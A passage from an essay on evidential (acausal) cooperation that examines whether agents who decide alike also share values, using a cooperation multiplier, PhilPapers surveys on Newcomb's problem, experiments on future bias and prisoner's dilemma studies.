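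AIs could also be an exception to Buhler's claim that whatever makes agents decide alike tends to give them similar values. Genes and upbringing shape both a person's reasoning and her values, but engineers might give the same decision procedure to many systems with different goals. Oesterheld suggests that the decisions of two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory may correlate more than those of two humans who are not copies. Such AIs could be excellent partners for acausal cooperation with each other, even if human choices provided almost no evidence about theirs.

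Differences in knowledge can weaken the correlation too. A distant superintelligence might already know what we will do, in which case its own choice would give it no evidence about our actions. Our choices might still give us evidence about what it does, so the influence could run in only one direction.

Finnveden leaves open whether ECL gives humans any reason to care about the values of distant AIs. He would be surprised if it recommended giving the values of either a random AI or a random alien civilization more than half as much weight as our own.

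## How much does the link between decisions and values matter, and what evidence is there?

A link between decisions and values rules out large gains from acausal cooperation only if it is extremely tight. To see why, sort the agents whose choices correlate with yours into allies, who share your idiosyncratic value, and strangers, who don't. Assume that everyone in both groups shares your consensus value. Allies then appear in both halves of the multiplier and strangers only in the top half, so it simplifies to

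*M* = 1 + (number of strangers × your correlation with each) / (number of allies × your correlation with each)

You count as one of your own allies, with a correlation of 1.

### What the disagreement is worth

Suppose there are a billion strangers for every ally, and your correlation with allies is perfect. If your correlation with each stranger is 1%, *M* is 1 + 1,000,000,000 × 0.01, or about ten million. If your correlation with each stranger is one in a billion, *M* is 1 + 1, or 2.

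Even in the first case, your choice is a hundred times better evidence about an ally's choice than about a stranger's. So DiGiovanni could be right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, and the multiplier could still be huge. A tight link between decisions and values cancels the gain only if correlation falls about as fast as the number of agents with different values grows.

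Whether you need to know how tightly decisions are linked to values depends on *v*, the value you place on consensium relative to your own good. You should fund consensium if *v* is above one ten-millionth when *M* is ten million, but only if *v* is above one half when *M* is 2. Someone with a *v* of 0.6 should fund it in both cases, and someone with a *v* of one in a billion should fund it in neither. The tightness of the link matters only to people whose *v* falls between the two thresholds. The next table shows how much correlation with strangers they need, for the same population.

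| Value of consensium relative to your own good (*v*) | Correlation with each stranger must exceed |
|---|---|
| One half | One in a billion |
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About one in a thousand |
| One in a billion | Almost 1 |

Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion. If the ratio is a few thousand, a correlation of a few millionths would be enough. If it is a few billion, even perfect correlation with every stranger would not be enough unless there were more than a billion strangers per ally.

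A tight link between decisions and values lowers the multiplier less for an egoist, because her self-interest doesn't extend even to her near-copies. If she correlates only with a thousand of them, all of whom share her slight concern for consensium, her multiplier is 1,001. If she instead valued the welfare of anyone of her type, all thousand would share her values and her multiplier would be 1.

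### How quickly correlation would have to fall

The two cases treat all strangers alike, but some strangers differ from you only slightly. Consider again a value made up of 20 independent yes-or-no details, with agents evenly split on each. Suppose your correlation is 1 with agents who match you on every detail, and halves with each detail on which they differ. For every full match, there are 20 agents who differ on one detail, and their correlations add up to 20 × ½ = 10. For the 190 who differ on two details, the sum is 190 × ¼ = 47.5. The total across all agents, per full match, is (1 + ½)<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300.

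In general, if each difference leaves a fraction *r* of the correlation, the multiplier for a value with *k* details is

*M* = (1 + *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Correlation left after each difference (*r*) | *M* with 20 details | *M* with 100 details |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | About a million | About 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Half | About 3,300 | About 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| A tenth | About 7 | About 14,000 |
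| None | 1 | 1 |

If each difference halves the correlation, your correlation with someone who differs on all 20 details is about one in a million. The multiplier is still in the thousands because agents who differ on several details far outnumber full matches. If each difference instead removes nine tenths of the correlation, the gain nearly disappears for a value with 20 details but not for one with 100. Real values don't have equally important, independent details, so these figures only illustrate how steeply correlation must fall to eliminate the gain.

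### Being unsure about the link

Someone who is unsure how tight the link is should usually act more like a person who thinks it is loose. Under EDT, your correlation with a stranger is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely you think each is. Suppose you are 90% confident that the correlation with each stranger is one in a billion and 10% confident that it is 1%. The average is about 0.1%, and with a billion strangers per ally, *M* is about a million. That is a tenth of its value if you were sure of the looser link, but half a million times its value if you were sure of the tighter one.

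For *M* to fall to about 2, you would need to put the chance that the tight link is false below one in ten million. But anyone reluctant to gamble on small probabilities may still refuse, since in this example there is a 90% chance that strangers contribute almost nothing.

### What philosophers' answers reveal

The available evidence comes from humans, mostly answering hypothetical questions. It can't measure correlation with distant minds, because people who agree with one another share a species and a planet, and often teachers and books, and because agreement isn't the same as correlation. But surveys can test the narrower claim that people who accept a given decision theory mostly belong to one moral camp.

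In 2009, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked 931 philosophers about Newcomb's problem and many other questions. Taking only the closed box ("one-boxing") fits EDT, and taking both ("two-boxing") fits CDT. Oesterheld looked up which other views correlated with each answer. A correlation coefficient of 0 means that two views are unrelated, and 1 means that they always go together.

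| View | Goes with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Describing one's own work as Wittgensteinian | One-boxing | 0.15 |
| Denying that the mind is physical | One-boxing | 0.139 |
| Rejecting communitarian political philosophy | Two-boxing | 0.128 |
| Atheism | Two-boxing | 0.125 |
| Holding that one can judge an act right without being moved to do it | Two-boxing | 0.102 |

These associations are weak. Even a coefficient of 0.15 means that one view accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. For comparison, PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* gives 0.562 for moral realism and the view that moral judgments express beliefs, two positions that naturally go together. Only 490 philosophers chose a side on Newcomb's problem, so chance alone could easily produce coefficients of up to about 0.09. The coefficients in the table are also among the largest from a long list of questions.

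The survey also included the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The association between answers to the trolley problem and answers to Newcomb's problem was too weak for the website to list. Oesterheld concluded that the survey offered little insight into the values of likely cooperators.

When PhilPapers repeated the exercise in 2020, 31% of respondents favored one box and 39% favored two, according to its *Survey Results*. These figures cover 1,071 people and exclude another 714 who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. About 44% of those who chose a side were one-boxers.

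A commenter on the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* listed 17 groups in which one-boxers were at least as numerous as two-boxers. Virtue ethicists, who put good character at the center of ethics, favored one box by 112 to 100. Communitarians favored it by 84 to 67, and people who saw nothing wrong with eating meat split 168 to 168. The commenter found these groups by searching through the answers to many questions, so some of them may be flukes.

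One explanation other participants suggested was that these views are more common among philosophers with weaker ties to the analytic mainstream, where two-boxing is popular. That would be a case of Buhler's common origins. Another was that virtue ethicists consider taking the second box greedy. Their values would then affect their answer directly, whatever decision theory they accepted.

Whatever the explanation, the difference is far too small to cancel the gains from cooperation. Suppose a virtue ethicist correlates equally with all one-boxers and not at all with two-boxers. Among those who chose a side, about 53% of virtue ethicists were one-boxers, compared with 44% of all philosophers. Her correlation with a randomly chosen philosopher would then be about a sixth lower than with a fellow virtue ethicist. If the same were true of distant agents, a multiplier of ten million would fall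 to about 8.4 million.

This calculation covers only the first of Buhler's conditions for correlation, that two agents' decision theories are compatible. Two one-boxers could still process evidence too differently for their choices to correlate. The survey also measured which moral theories philosophers accepted, not what they wanted for themselves or their families. Whether or not two philosophers agree about virtue, their private attachments may be similar or different.

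### Training and community

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 21% of the 48 decision theorists favored taking one box in Newcomb's problem and 73% favored taking two. The earlier post *Philosophers and atheists break for two-boxing* reports that in the first survey, philosophy undergraduates favored one box by 40 to 35, while faculty favored two by 292 to 198.

The surveys compared different people at one time, so they don't show whether studying Newcomb's problem turns people into two-boxers. Students who find two-boxing natural may be more likely to stay in philosophy. Nobody tracked the students' values over time either. If studying the problem does turn people into two-boxers without changing what they care about, then a person's decision procedure can change while their values stay the same.

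On LessWrong, by contrast, Oesterheld reports that one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one in the forum's 2012 and 2013 surveys. In an earlier survey, most members said they would cooperate with one another in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Members were also overwhelmingly liberal and more concerned about animals than most people in Western countries, and many were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

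Members of this community read the same essays on decision theory and ethics and may have picked up their views on both together, so they are weaker evidence that people who make decisions in similar ways also have similar values. Among professional philosophers, one-boxing is more popular with virtue ethicists and communitarians. Oesterheld, a one-boxer himself, notes that two-boxing is slightly more common among the philosophers he otherwise agrees with. The values that accompany one-boxing seem to depend on where people learned about it. This suggests that the link is partly an accident of history, and agents elsewhere may have very different histories.

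Philosophers also don't always act on their stated views. Oesterheld cites research finding that ethicists are much more likely than other people to condemn eating meat, but differ little, if at all, in how much of it they eat. Someone's answer to a thought experiment like Newcomb's problem may be an even poorer guide to what they would do if they had to give up real resources.

### A test involving an indexical value

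One study compared people's answers to Newcomb's problem with their future bias, a preference for painful experiences to be in the past and pleasant ones to be in the future. Many people have this preference. It is indexical because it changes as "now" moves, even though the person's life as a whole stays the same.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a reason to expect two-boxers to be more future-biased. Two-boxers argue that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so there is no point in thinking about the prediction. People who defend future bias sometimes argue similarly that past pain is over and done with.

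In two online experiments, participants imagined being on a game show where the host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already put $1 million in their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse the $1,000. Participants also imagined waking up unable to remember whether they had already taken a necessary pill that causes pain or, in another version, pleasure. They said whether they would rather learn that they had taken it or that they still had to.

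| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after exclusions | 99 | 92 |
| Refused the $1,000 (one-boxers) | 84 | 31 |
| Future-biased one-boxers | 36% | 42% |
| Future-biased two-boxers | 40% | 38% |

Neither experiment found an association between one-boxing and future bias. Across both, 37% of one-boxers and 38% of two-boxers were future-biased, and the margin of error on the difference was about 14 percentage points. The results count against a strong link, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also excluded more than two thirds of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks or misunderstanding the stories.

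The share of one-boxers fell from 85% in the first experiment to 34% in the second. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine collects its information before the show, and two questions about what happens when it predicts wrongly. They also used a different recruitment website. They suspect that the extra questions caused most of the drop by reminding people that their choice doesn't affect whether the money is there. In three earlier studies with other wordings, between 65% and 89% of participants were one-boxers.

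If such small changes can reverse the majority, a person's answer is weak evidence of any settled way of deciding. A causal theorist would take the $1,000 but would prefer to learn that she had refused it, since that would mean she was almost certainly a millionaire. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the money said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it, so few of them seem to have been reasoning as causal theorists do. Because such answers are unreliable, the weak associations in these studies may understate any real link between decisions and values.

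### Do people expect others to choose as they do?

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperate tend to think that the other player will make the same choice. Oesterheld cites a 2009 study by Fischer in which participants who thought a matching choice was more probable were more likely to cooperate. We would expect this if people treat their own choices as evidence about others. But the decision to cooperate could instead shape the belief, since someone who has decided to cooperate out of kindness may then assume that most people are kind.

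Oesterheld also cites experimental evidence that people defect less when they don't know what the other player has done. He points out that generosity or concern for one's reputation can't easily explain this, since both should make people most cooperative toward someone they know has cooperated. Differences in values can't explain the pattern either, because the same participants faced every condition, but this also means it isn't evidence about whether people with different values would respond alike.

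Hofstadter's friends show why expecting others to be similar isn't enough to make someone cooperate. One of them, Scott Buresh, assumed everyone had gone through the same mental process as he had. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn more by defecting, and defected. He had used his inclination, but not his final choice, as evidence about the others, so his estimate was the same whichever way he replied.

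The players who did cooperate had very different reasons. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would feel better about cooperating, even for less money. Charles Brenner didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Anyone who understood these reasons would not have treated one player's choice as evidence about what the others would choose.

To study the link between decisions and values in humans, researchers could randomly vary what each player is told about the other's values. They could then ask each player how likely the other is to cooperate if she cooperates herself, and how likely if she defects. The difference between the two answers would show how much correlation people expect with those who share their values and with those who don't. This would measure only people's expectations, which might be wrong even about other humans.

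### Who takes up the argument

Oesterheld thinks most people have no strong intuitions in favor of evidential cooperation, so those who take it seriously probably don't correlate much with the average person. If so, the strangers who matter are mostly other people who find the argument convincing, and their values may be unusual.

Oesterheld guesses that acausal cooperation appeals to people who are curious and enjoy abstract questions, because the idea is strange and has few everyday uses. It probably also attracts those who have most to gain from cooperation, such as people whose values differ sharply from the mainstream around them. The LessWrong surveys suggest that supporters will be liberal, but Oesterheld cites a study suggesting that people who see themselves as similar to others tend to be conservative.

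Abstract thinking may affect what people value. Oesterheld mentions research by Napier and Luguri in which an abstract mindset weakened people's preferences for loyalty, authority and purity, the values that differ most from group to group. If the same is true of distant agents, those who think about acausal cooperation may care less than others about their own tribe, which would make it easier to find a consensus good. However, Oesterheld warns that findings in social psychology often fail to hold up or generalize.

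The first people to adopt an idea may also differ from those who adopt it later. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who needed rare technical skills and were very different from the general public. Once they had made computers easier to use, ordinary people soon outnumbered them. He doubts that acausal cooperation will become as popular as computers. But if it spreads, here or elsewhere, the typical cooperator may have much more ordinary values than the few people who argue about it now.
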